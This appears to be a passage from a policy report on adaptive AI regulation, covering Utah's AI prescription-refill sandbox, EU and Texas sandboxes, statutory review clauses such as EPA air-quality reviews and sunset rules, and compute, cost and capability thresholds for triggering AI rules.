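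The choice between those two figures could decide a trial's outcome. Nolla's pilot, for instance, needs at least 95 per cent agreement before physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, so it would meet the standard at 97 per cent but not at 91. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians disagree with each other, so the office expects companies to publish that comparison. Yesil also cautions that agreement with a reviewer does not prove that automated refills prevent harm over time.

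Utah extended its experiment in October 2026 with three new pilots, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). They cover refills, acne treatments and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually provide care without human review.

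Laws that Utah changed because of a trial are harder to find. The office supported a 2025 statute on mental health chatbots, which limits how they use personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The legislature passed it only a few months after the ElizaChat agreement, too soon for the trial to have produced much data, though negotiating the agreement may have taught officials something. The clearest changes are in the contracts. The office tightened Doctronic's threshold, originally 250 prescriptions across all medicines combined, and removed two drugs from the list.

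### Texas, Europe and a federal proposal

Texas created its sandbox in the same law that set its general AI rules, in force since January 2026. Under the state's *Business and Commerce Code*, a participant can test an AI system without a state licence or registration. According to the law firm Ogletree, tests may last up to 36 months, and companies must report every quarter on performance, risks, benefits and what they have done to reduce the risks. The state department that runs the programme must consult a new AI council, but GovTech reported in 2026 that the council's members had not yet been appointed.

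European sandboxes mostly help companies comply with a rule instead of lifting it. Spain began a pilot under a decree of November 2023, before the European Union (EU) had adopted its AI Act, and selected 12 high-risk systems in 2025. The decree allowed the programme 36 months. Companies assessed their own systems against the Act's coming requirements and reported the results, which Spain's AI agency used to write practical guides. The pilot could show which requirements were unclear or expensive, but not whether the requirements were necessary, because no company tried doing without them.

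The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox. Participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines but remain liable for damage. Each participant gets an exit report, and national authorities must report every year on what they have learned, including any reasons to revise the Act. The EU postponed the deadline for opening the sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027 and also delayed other parts of the Act. Countries that use the extra year will send their first reports a year later, so legislators will have less evidence when they next revise the law.

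| Sandbox | Participants | Longest term | Companies' reports | Rules changed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | At least seven companies | Three years | Monthly, quarterly and yearly | Terms of the contracts, no clear case of a statute |
| Texas | None reported so far | Three years | Quarterly | None |
| Spain | 12 high-risk systems | Three years for the whole programme | Assessments of their own compliance | Practical guides, no law |
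| EU countries | Varies, sandboxes due by August 2027 | Depends on the project | Material for an exit report | None yet |

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, the law firm Hooper Lundy reports. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to the ten-year limit. Officials would have regular chances to end a waiver, but the repeated renewals of the Internet tax ban suggest they may not use them. Ten years is also long for a trial, because a company would probably replace its AI system several times, and reports from the second year would describe a product that no longer existed. By the later renewals, the waiver would work more like a private exemption from the law than a trial.

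### Selected companies and friendly regulators

Sandboxes deliberately admit unusual companies. To enter Utah's, a company must show that it has the necessary technical skill, enough money and a plan for monitoring risks. It also tests its product on selected customers. Nolla, for example, cannot treat minors, pregnant people or people with severe acne. These limits protect patients, but they also make a good result weak evidence about less careful companies or sicker patients.

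Suppose that companies in the sandbox make one serious mistake in 10,000 cases, while the average company that would enter an open market makes one in 2,000. A legislature that repealed the rule because of the trial would get five times the harm it expected. It could avoid this by writing the sandbox's entry conditions into the new law. If more qualified companies apply than a sandbox can supervise, the regulator could choose among them by lottery. Comparing the companies admitted with those that lost the lottery would be a fair test, which even the British study lacks.

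Regulators may also grow too close to the companies. An office that spends months negotiating an agreement with a company, then meets with it every month, has some reason to want the trial to succeed. The Utah Department of Commerce, which houses the office that judges whether Doctronic's product is safe, praised "mission-driven companies" when it announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

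On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to ask the state to suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. The board said it had heard of the agreement only after patients could use the system. It also argued that every refill needs a new clinical judgement, because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that physicians were still approving every refill, and that the board's role was advisory. It also objected that the members had acted outside a public meeting. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the programme's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them doctors.

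This looks like an office defending its project, but later events make it less likely that the company had captured the office. The licensing board now has a working group that reviews proposals with the office, and new applications will also go to outside evaluators. The office also published the testers' unfavourable findings. Still, the board got a regular part in the process only after outsiders complained, and the office chooses which evaluators to approve. A legislature could reduce this conflict of interest by having a body that did not negotiate the agreement judge the results.

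### What a clean record can rule out

Even a careful regulator with honest data can miss a rare harm. Suppose that every use of a product has the same unknown probability p of causing severe harm, and that the uses are independent. The chance that n uses all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, set that chance to 5 per cent:

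(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Uses without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm | Chance of seeing any harm if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Almost 100% |

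The first row shows Utah's threshold of 250 prescriptions. If physicians reviewed 250 refills in one group of medicines and found no recommendation that would have done severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, or 12,000 dangerous recommendations in a million refills. The real rate is probably far lower because the software only renews medicines that patients already take, but the 250 cases add little evidence for this. Reviewing 250 cases is much better at detecting common errors. If the software went wrong in one case in 50, the chance of finding no errors in 250 cases would be under 1 per cent.

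The change to Doctronic's contract therefore makes sense. Utah's longest drug lists have about 200 entries, so 250 refills spread over one would average little more than one per drug. Counting each group separately gives the office a much better chance of noticing a problem that affects only one kind of medicine.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI. One piece of software will tend to repeat the same mistake with every patient who has the same combination of conditions, whereas different physicians make different mistakes. If few such patients enrol, 250 refills may include only a few useful tests. An update to the software can introduce new errors, so the regulator may have to start counting again.

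The arithmetic can help set the length of a trial. To rule out a rate of severe harm above one in 10,000, a legislature needs 30,000 cases without severe harm. A company that handles 500 cases a month would take five years to supply them, longer than Utah allows, while one that handles 10,000 would take three months. A fixed term is therefore too short for the first company and needlessly long for the second, unless the agreement also specifies a number of cases, as Utah's phases do.

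Testing more cases also exposes more people to harm. If the software makes a harmful mistake with one in 10,000 patients, a trial with 30,000 patients and no physician to catch mistakes will harm three of them on average. Regulators can avoid some of this harm by running the software on old records and comparing its recommendations with what happened to the patients. This works for prescription refills because the records contain most of the relevant information. No sandbox can supply enough cases of a harm that could kill thousands of people at once, because even the first case would be a disaster.

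## Audits of mandated reviews

A sandbox can produce evidence about a rule, but somebody still has to reopen the rule and use that evidence. Many laws require officials to do this on a schedule, as *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends for new technologies. An auditor can check whether a review happened on time, whether it used new evidence, and whether the rule changed. Even a timely review achieves little if it considers no new evidence. The review may still have worked if the rule stays the same, since the evidence may support keeping it.

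### Five-year reviews of air-quality standards

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit six common air pollutants and review each limit at least every five years. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reports that Congress added the review requirement in 1977 as a last-minute detail while reconciling two versions of a bill.

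EPA's research staff start a review by summarising what is known about a pollutant's effects on health. A committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new limit, and the head of the agency decides. The scientists who assess the evidence therefore work somewhat separately from the officials who weigh it against other concerns.

EPA has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. Esworthy's *Air Quality* (2015) attributes the tighter limit on fine particles that EPA published in January 2013 partly to a court order. Another order gave the agency until 1 October 2015 to finish its ozone review (Congressional Research Service, *Clean Air Issues in the 114th Congress*, 2015), and EPA revised the limit that year. A court-enforced settlement, EPA's *Consent Decree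 Establishing Schedule for Final ISA, and Proposed and Final Rulemakings* (2017), set the dates for nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide.

The law firm Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) describes where each review stood in April 2026. The last column shows the date five years after the latest review.

| Pollutant | Latest review | Result | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | Kept the 1971 limit | 2016 |
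| Lead | 2016 | Kept the 2008 limit | 2021 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | Kept the 2010 limit | 2023 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | Kept the 2010 limit | 2024 |
| Ozone | 2020 | Kept the 2015 limit | 2025 |
| Fine particles | 2024 | Tightened the limit | 2029 |

Five of the six reviews were overdue, one by about ten years, yet nobody was suing to force them. Environmental groups usually bring these cases, but they expected the Trump administration to reach conclusions they would dislike. Such groups still sue over missed deadlines when they expect a result they like. In April 2026, several sued EPA for failing to identify the areas that violate the 2024 limit on fine particles, a step due within two years.

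A deadline that outsiders can enforce in court works only when some outsider wants the review. Suppose a group values a stricter limit at 100 and a weaker one at −100, and a lawsuit costs 5. If a review has a 60 per cent chance of tightening the limit and a 10 per cent chance of loosening it, suing is worth 60 − 10 − 5 = 45. If a new administration reverses those odds, suing is worth 10 − 60 − 5 = −55, and the group won't sue. Companies that want a weaker limit could sue instead, but they may find it easier to ask a sympathetic administration for one. A review duty in an AI law could go unenforced after an election for the same reason.

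Some of the reviews that did happen changed policy a great deal. EPA first regulated visible smoke, measured as the total weight of particles in the air. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it shifted to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5. Congress paid for much of the research, and the National Academy of Sciences helped plan a ten-year research programme for the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that Clean Air Act rules supply about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all US regulation, and that controlling particles supplies 90 per cent of those. Particles, the pollutant whose rules EPA has revised most thoroughly, would therefore account for about two-thirds of the total. McCray and colleagues cannot show that the shift to smaller particles depended on scheduled reviews, but they doubt it would have come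 as quickly without them.

An agency can also meet a review deadline by skipping steps. EPA finished its 2020 ozone review within five years, but the American Lung Association (2021), which campaigns for stricter limits, complained that the agency had started late, dropped key steps, and disbanded or failed to convene expert panels for both ozone and particles. EPA kept the particle limit in 2020, tightened it in 2024 under a new president, and then, under the next president, asked a court to cancel the tighter limit. Scientific evidence does not change back and forth that quickly, so at least some of these decisions must have depended on who was in office.

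### Ten-year reviews of small-business rules

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 covers almost the whole federal government. If a rule has a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", the agency must review it within ten years and decide whether to keep, amend or repeal it. Congress defined neither "significant" nor "substantial", so each agency decides which of its rules it must review.

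Most agencies chose to review few rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* (2008) reports that in 1992 a Small Business Administration official asked at least 83 departments and agencies what they had done. Of the 55 that replied, 13 had published the review plan the law required, and most of the others said that none of their rules had a large enough impact to need review. In December 2004, agencies listed 408 planned actions that might significantly affect small entities but only 31 upcoming reviews, 27 of which they had already listed in June. The Service estimated that agencies were reviewing less than a tenth of the rules that affect small entities. The estimate is rough because nobody kept a full list of the rules due for review.

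GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1999) found that agencies interpreted the review requirement differently. EPA thought it covered rules that had a large impact when issued, while the Department of Transportation thought it covered rules that have one now. Other agencies attributed a rule's impact to the underlying statute and concluded that the rule needed no review. Some asked whether amending a rule restarted the ten-year clock. If it did, an agency could avoid reviews forever by making one small amendment per decade. At EPA, a rule could cost more than 5,000 small businesses over $5,000 each and still not count as significant. The American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* adds that agencies face no consequences for skipping a review.

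GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) audited nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of all kinds between 2001 and 2006. The most common result of a mandated review was no change, whereas officials said that reviews they had chosen to do led to action more often. At EPA, 63 of the 64 rule changes listed in one government agenda came from the agency's own initiative. The Department of Agriculture's marketing service completed 11 section 610 reviews and made no changes. In nine cases, it explained that it had already amended the rules many times as markets changed.

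The lower rate of change among mandated reviews does not show that mandates are useless, because agencies start voluntary reviews when somebody has already spotted a problem. Suppose an agency reviews 100 rules because of their age, and five need changing. It also reviews 20 rules because firms have complained, and 15 need changing. Equally careful reviews would then change 5 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second. Some agencies also told GAO that they normally wrote up a review only if it changed a rule, so many voluntary reviews that changed nothing may have left no record.

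Mandated reviews can find problems that complaints miss or fail to resolve. The workplace safety agency OSHA reviewed a 1988 standard for mechanical presses and learned that no company had ever been able to use it, because it required a form of validation that nobody offered. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, did better than most with the reviews required by a separate law on financial rules. Those reviews led to at least four rule changes, and the agency joined other regulators in sending Congress more than 180 proposals, some of which became law. But RegReport's *Federal Financial Agencies Reg Flexibility Impact Reviews Need Improvement, GAO Testifies* (2018) describes weaknesses that GAO later found in financial regulators' reviews.

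### Surveys of periodic review

McCray and colleagues looked for programmes that practise what they call "planned adaptation", which means gathering new evidence and then using it to reconsider the rule. From government reports and interviews, they collected 32 initiatives that supposedly revisited old rules, and only five qualified. More than half failed because the researchers could not confirm that the programme had operated or had changed anything of substance. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, with no sign that the reviews had taken place.

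Some other agencies cut rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used any of them to adjust a rule.

The five survivors covered air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. In each, one body assesses the evidence and another decides what to do about it. This separation is clearest in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident but cannot write rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes them, has no part in the Board's deliberations about the cause. Congress made the Board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the regulator of resisting the Board's advice. The Board has made over 10,000 recommendations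 across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of them.

The Board has no fixed review schedule. Congress funds its investigators in advance, and they start work when an accident happens, which may suit AI incidents better than a five-year cycle would. Without secure funding, reviews can be delayed. Scientists used to update recommended nutrient intakes about every five years, but after core funding ended in 1995, each review had to wait for sponsors. A 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine sponsors.

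The researchers searched informally and looked mostly at health, safety and the environment, so five in 32 is not an estimate of how often reviews work. Their explanation for finding so few is still useful. Agencies dislike reopening settled decisions, and firms may prefer a poor rule to a changing one. Advocacy groups may fear that better-funded opponents would win if a rule were reopened. In all five programmes, the pressure to adapt came from outside the agency.

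Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University reached similar conclusions in a 2021 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure. Their summary in The Regulatory Review, *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), reports that at least 20 federal statutes require reviews at fixed intervals and at least 20 more require them "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies carry out these reviews inconsistently, but their staff said they were more likely to conduct them when a statute specifies the number of years. Bennear and Wiener count the air-quality reviews among the most successful, which suggests that the usual standard is low.

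They also found that statutes rarely give a reason for the review interval they set. Neither of the two proposed freezes on state AI laws explains its length either. They argue that reviews should be more frequent where conditions change quickly and less frequent where each review is costly. The simple model of review intervals used earlier for AI leads to the same conclusion, but it assumes that reviews take place when they are due, which does not always happen. EPA, for example, reviewed its limits for lead, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide eight or nine years after setting them. A legislature that wants AI rules reviewed every three years therefore needs to do more than write that interval into the statute.

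### Rules that expire unless somebody reviews them

One remedy for neglected reviews is to make a rule expire unless it is reviewed. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted such a policy for most of its regulations. Each would expire ten years after HHS issued or last reviewed it, though old regulations would get at least five years' grace. The policy covered more than 17,000 regulations, according to McGuireWoods' *HHS Draws Curtain on the Healthcare Regulatory SUNSET Final Rule* (2022).

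Santa Clara County in California and other plaintiffs sued in March 2021. The Biden administration postponed the policy twice and withdrew it in May 2022, before it took effect. Both sides had asked the court to pause the case, so no judge had ruled on whether the policy was lawful.

HHS's *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022) explains the withdrawal. The original analysis, drafted by an outside economist, had assumed that a first assessment of a regulation would take three to ten hours. HHS raised the estimate to 40 to 100 hours because staff would have to collect data, invite comments and publish their analysis. If all 17,000 regulations needed separate assessments, the work would take one person 340 to 850 years, compared with at most 85 under the old assumption. HHS also concluded that it could not lawfully let a regulation lapse without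 considering the facts that had justified it. These views come from an administration that openly disliked the policy, but three hours does seem very little time for those tasks.

Automatic expiry can end useful rules when an agency runs out of time to review them. Suppose an agency has 100 rules, of which 90 are useful and ten are obsolete, and reviews 60 at random. An ordinary review duty would leave the other 40 in force, including about four obsolete ones, while automatic expiry would end all 40, including about 36 useful ones. In this example, expiry is the better policy only if keeping an obsolete rule does more than nine times as much harm as losing a useful one. Expiry would work better if the agency reviewed its most valuable rules first, provided it knew which they were and wanted to keep them.

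President Trump's April 2025 order on expiry dates for energy regulations revived the idea. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) defends it by arguing that "simply promising to review rules is insufficient" because an agency has too little incentive to keep the promise. The history of section 610 supports that argument. But the department also states a general policy of withdrawing any regulation that is neither required by statute nor critical to the public interest. The threat of expiry gives an agency with that aim no incentive to review its rules, though the agency must seek public comment before letting a rule lapse.

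The Department of Energy published its rule on 29 May 2026, eight months after the order's deadline of 30 September 2025 for it to take effect. The rule set one-year limits for 21 parts of the department's regulations and five-year limits for seven others, including those on classified information and worker safety. It left out the nuclear safety rules that support accident insurance for the department's contractors, because the possibility of expiry might have deterred them. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after critical comments, as Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports, but an identical proposal is still pending.

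The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) went further and set one-year limits on 53 regulations. Its rule took effect on 5 December 2025, except for one provision that it later dropped. The first expiry date is therefore 5 December 2026, for any regulation FERC has not extended. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also issued a similar rule and withdrew part of it. It is too early to say whether these deadlines have produced careful reviews, blanket extensions or accidental gaps in the law.

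### What makes a review count

A legislature can avoid the worst problems of both designs by attaching a smaller penalty to a missed review. The Congressional Research Service suggests withholding part of the agency's budget, which would pressure officials without removing the public's protection. A law could also transfer an overdue review to an independent body. Either remedy would work even if no outside group wanted to sue.

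A specific person or body has to be responsible for the review, preferably one that does not also defend the rule. GAO found that the Small Business Administration could not always explain why it had picked certain rules for review, because the staff involved had left and written nothing down. An AI law could give the assessment to a standing scientific panel and leave the decision to the regulator. The panel would need its own budget, or it might have to wait for sponsors, as the nutrition scientists did.

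Agencies need to start collecting data before a rule takes effect. Most agencies told GAO they had no record of conditions before their older rules took effect, so they could not measure what the rules had achieved. Collecting the data later can be slow. EPA's water office said getting approval to survey companies took longer than its annual review schedule allowed. If a law created a duty to report AI incidents, the regulator would want at least a rough count of incidents from the year before the duty began, even though many would have gone unrecorded. Without that count, a rise in reports after the law took effect could mean either more incidents or better reporting.

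Finally, whoever can change the rule should have to respond publicly to the findings. American law already has a modest version of this duty. Since 1946, anyone affected by a federal rule has been able to petition for its amendment, and the agency must explain any refusal to consider the request. *Periodic Retrospective Review*, a 2021 recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, asks agencies to publish their review plans and explain what information they considered. A duty to give reasons does not force anyone to change a rule, but it makes an awkward report harder to ignore and gives critics something specific to challenge.

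### Article 112 of the EU AI Act

EU laws often contain review clauses, and the European Parliament's research service has published running check-lists of them to help legislators track which evaluations are due. Such a list cannot show whether an evaluation contained anything new or whether anybody acted on it.

Article 112 of the AI Act is unusually detailed for a review clause. As the EU adopted it in 2024, it gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, this timetable:

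| Due | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year from August 2025 | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| August 2028, then every four years | New areas of high-risk use, transparency duties and supervision |
| August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a new agency to enforce it |
| August 2031 | How well enforcement has worked |

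The Commission can change some parts of the Act through "delegated acts", which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. It can add a high-risk use if it is in an area already listed, such as employment or education, and is at least as risky as the uses listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection. It can also update technical documentation requirements and the compute threshold for the most powerful general models. Adding a new area, banning another practice or changing the main duties requires ordinary legislation. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

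This split addresses one weakness of review clauses, because the reviewer can act on its findings for part of the Act. It also means the Commission assesses the evidence, proposes amendments and, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, without the separation that McCray and colleagues found in all five of their working programmes. The Parliament, the Council or a member state could take the Commission to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to produce a required report, but citizens and advocacy groups would find that much harder. The Commission must attach a proposal to its 2029 report "where appropriate", but there is no deadline for a vote on it.

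Only the yearly assessments have fallen due so far, in August 2025 and August 2026. It is not clear whether the Commission delivered either. The article requires the Commission to send its findings to the Parliament and the Council but does not expressly require it to publish them, so it is hard for outsiders to check even whether the assessments were on time.

The EU has already amended the Act outside the mandated reviews. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the dates for several high-risk obligations. The change came two years before the first of the larger reviews, which fits GAO's finding that officials mostly change rules at their own discretion rather than on a set schedule. It will also leave the Commission with less experience of those obligations to evaluate in 2028, unless the review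 date moves too.

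## Tests of possible triggers: compute, capability, incidents

The EU's AI Act sets fixed dates for its reviews, regardless of what AI can do by then. A legislature can instead write a rule that takes effect only if a specified event happens. Winter and Bullock call such rules "if-then commitments" and recommend them as one way to keep AI law flexible.

A complete trigger has five parts: an indicator, a threshold, somebody to measure it, a legal consequence, and a default if the measurement fails. Suppose Congress froze state laws on AI development for three years but added a trigger. Every quarter, a federal testing office would test the leading models on a fixed set of hacking tasks. If any model completed 60 per cent of them, the freeze would end 90 days later. The freeze would also end if the office published no results for two consecutive quarters. Without this default, an administration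 that liked the freeze could preserve it by cutting the office's budget.

In aviation, a software tool used in certifying aircraft loses its approval when its operating environment changes, unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent (Zietsman 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). AI rules are more lenient. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act requires developers to reassess their most powerful models when capabilities change materially, but the developers decide which changes are material (Kwon and Casper 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Rules triggered by conditions also make it harder for companies to plan. The EU dropped the idea of starting some duties once technical standards were ready and chose fixed dates instead.

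A good indicator would track risk closely, give early warning, be hard to manipulate and stay meaningful for as long as the law lasts. None of the four main candidates meets all of these criteria.

| Indicator | Tracks risk | Earliest warning | How to game it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Before training | Under-report, or build on existing models | Quickly |
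| Training cost | Loosely | Before training | Choose which costs to count | Quickly |
| Capability tests | Closely, for the abilities tested | After some training | Test half-heartedly | Until models outgrow the test |
| Incident reports | Closely for common harms, poorly for rare ones | After something goes wrong | Don't report | Slowly |

### Training compute

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model became the standard indicator because developers can estimate it while planning a training run and it gives some indication of what the model will be able to do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is the most suitable measure for identifying general models that deserve closer scrutiny. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the EU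 when they commit the resources, before training begins.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

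The number of models above each compute threshold is growing every year. In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) forecast the totals for later years.

| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
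|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (range 103–306) | 81 (range 45–148) |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | Not given | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

In April 2025, by contrast, only two public models exceeded 10^26. A regulator that prepares for a handful of models may soon have dozens to oversee. The EU has had the power to demand access to leading models since 2 August 2026, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies three to nine models above the EU threshold for each staff member by the end of 2028. Some of those models will never reach the European market, and the unit may grow, but it would need many more staff to evaluate the rest.

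The line also misses a growing number of capable models, because better methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If methods improve threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's line. A fixed threshold therefore ends up covering large models that have become ordinary while missing small ones that can do what only the largest could do before.

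Reasoning at run time makes this worse, because a trained model can attempt a problem many times or work through it at length. If one attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answer, such as whether a piece of code breaks into a system. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at run time. None of the EU, US and British thresholds that Ansari surveyed counts run-time compute.

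A law could also provide for monitoring models as they run. Ansari rates 20 ways to do this and finds that the technology for 15 is already in commercial use, though none would be adequate against a highly capable state operator. Cloud companies also can't monitor models that people download and run on their own machines.

Some models may be risky without being large. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a biology model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The European Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This power matters because a compute threshold will keep missing specialised models however often officials update it.

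Outsiders cannot easily check the figures. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reports that the jurisdictions it covers all rely on what developers tell them and have no independent technical way to verify it. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, and in tests its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With errors of that size, a model estimated at 6 × 10^24 operations could easily exceed the EU's threshold.

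### Who moves the number

Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission document from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and postponed the criteria for designating models individually. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

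The Act's wording makes the delay awkward. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed, so the presumption will be wrong about more and more models. A developer can contest it by showing that its model poses no systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. This is a sensible way to handle a few wrongly flagged models, but if there are a hundred, it would be better to update the threshold.

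SB 53 sets its threshold in the statute, so the California legislature would have to amend the law to change it. Winter and Bullock want agencies to set such definitions. They accept that this gives unelected officials a great deal of power, and suggest that legislators limit the agency's authority and supervise its work. The Commission's record suggests that a regulator with the power to update quickly may still be slow to do so.

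A compute threshold could also adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plan its staffing around. But the rule selects models by their relative training compute, regardless of how dangerous they are. If a model that can help design a pathogen is just above the threshold this year, an equally dangerous one released two years later will probably fall below it, even though it may be cheaper and far more people may be able to run it. A moving threshold is therefore better suited to duties meant for the leading developers, such as reporting new abilities, than to safeguards against an ability that stays dangerous.

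Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, conclude that compute should not be used alone and may work best as a low-effort first filter. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also objects that thresholds based on a single measure depart from the Act's technologically neutral approach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and would use compute as the trigger for pausing development. It argues that tests cannot cover every danger of an advanced system, so they should help recalibrate the compute threshold, not replace it. That is a fair point about unknown dangers, but compute seems safer to use as a filter, because wrongly flagging an ordinary model would then lead to a round of testing instead of a halt in development.

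### Training cost

According to Winter and Bullock, earlier versions of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, had a definition that officials could update more easily. The final bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs was probably added to reassure start-ups that only very large businesses would be affected. A founder who had raised $20 million could tell at once that the law would not apply, which is harder to tell from a count of computing operations.

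DeepSeek soon made the $100 million threshold look out of date, although its reported $6 million covered only a final training run. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries, and the further training that turned the base model into DeepSeek-R1. Even at ten times that figure, the whole effort would have cost well under $100 million. DeepSeek's model might also have fallen below the EU's compute threshold, since Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP includes none from DeepSeek.

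A company could also exploit the gap between the cost of a final run and that of the whole project to understate its spending. It could classify failed runs as research, or rent chips from an affiliate at a low price. Legislators can specify which costs count and at what prices, but auditors would then have to examine the company's books, and the founder's quick check would become less reliable.

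In Epoch AI's median projection, compute for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and spending on its hardware grows about threefold, so large developers would outgrow a cost threshold more slowly than a compute threshold. But the cost of any given ability falls faster than the compute it needs, because chips improve as well as methods. If methods improve threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, an ability that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.35 million in three years. Raising the threshold with inflation would widen the gap between it and the cost of the ability. A legislature worried about a particular ability would have to lower the threshold, which would then cover the start-ups it wanted to exempt.

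### Capability tests

Tests of what a model can do come closer to measuring what lawmakers worry about. Bommasani and colleagues compare these tests to the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which laboratories check directly. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how anyone could verify that a system meets the definition.

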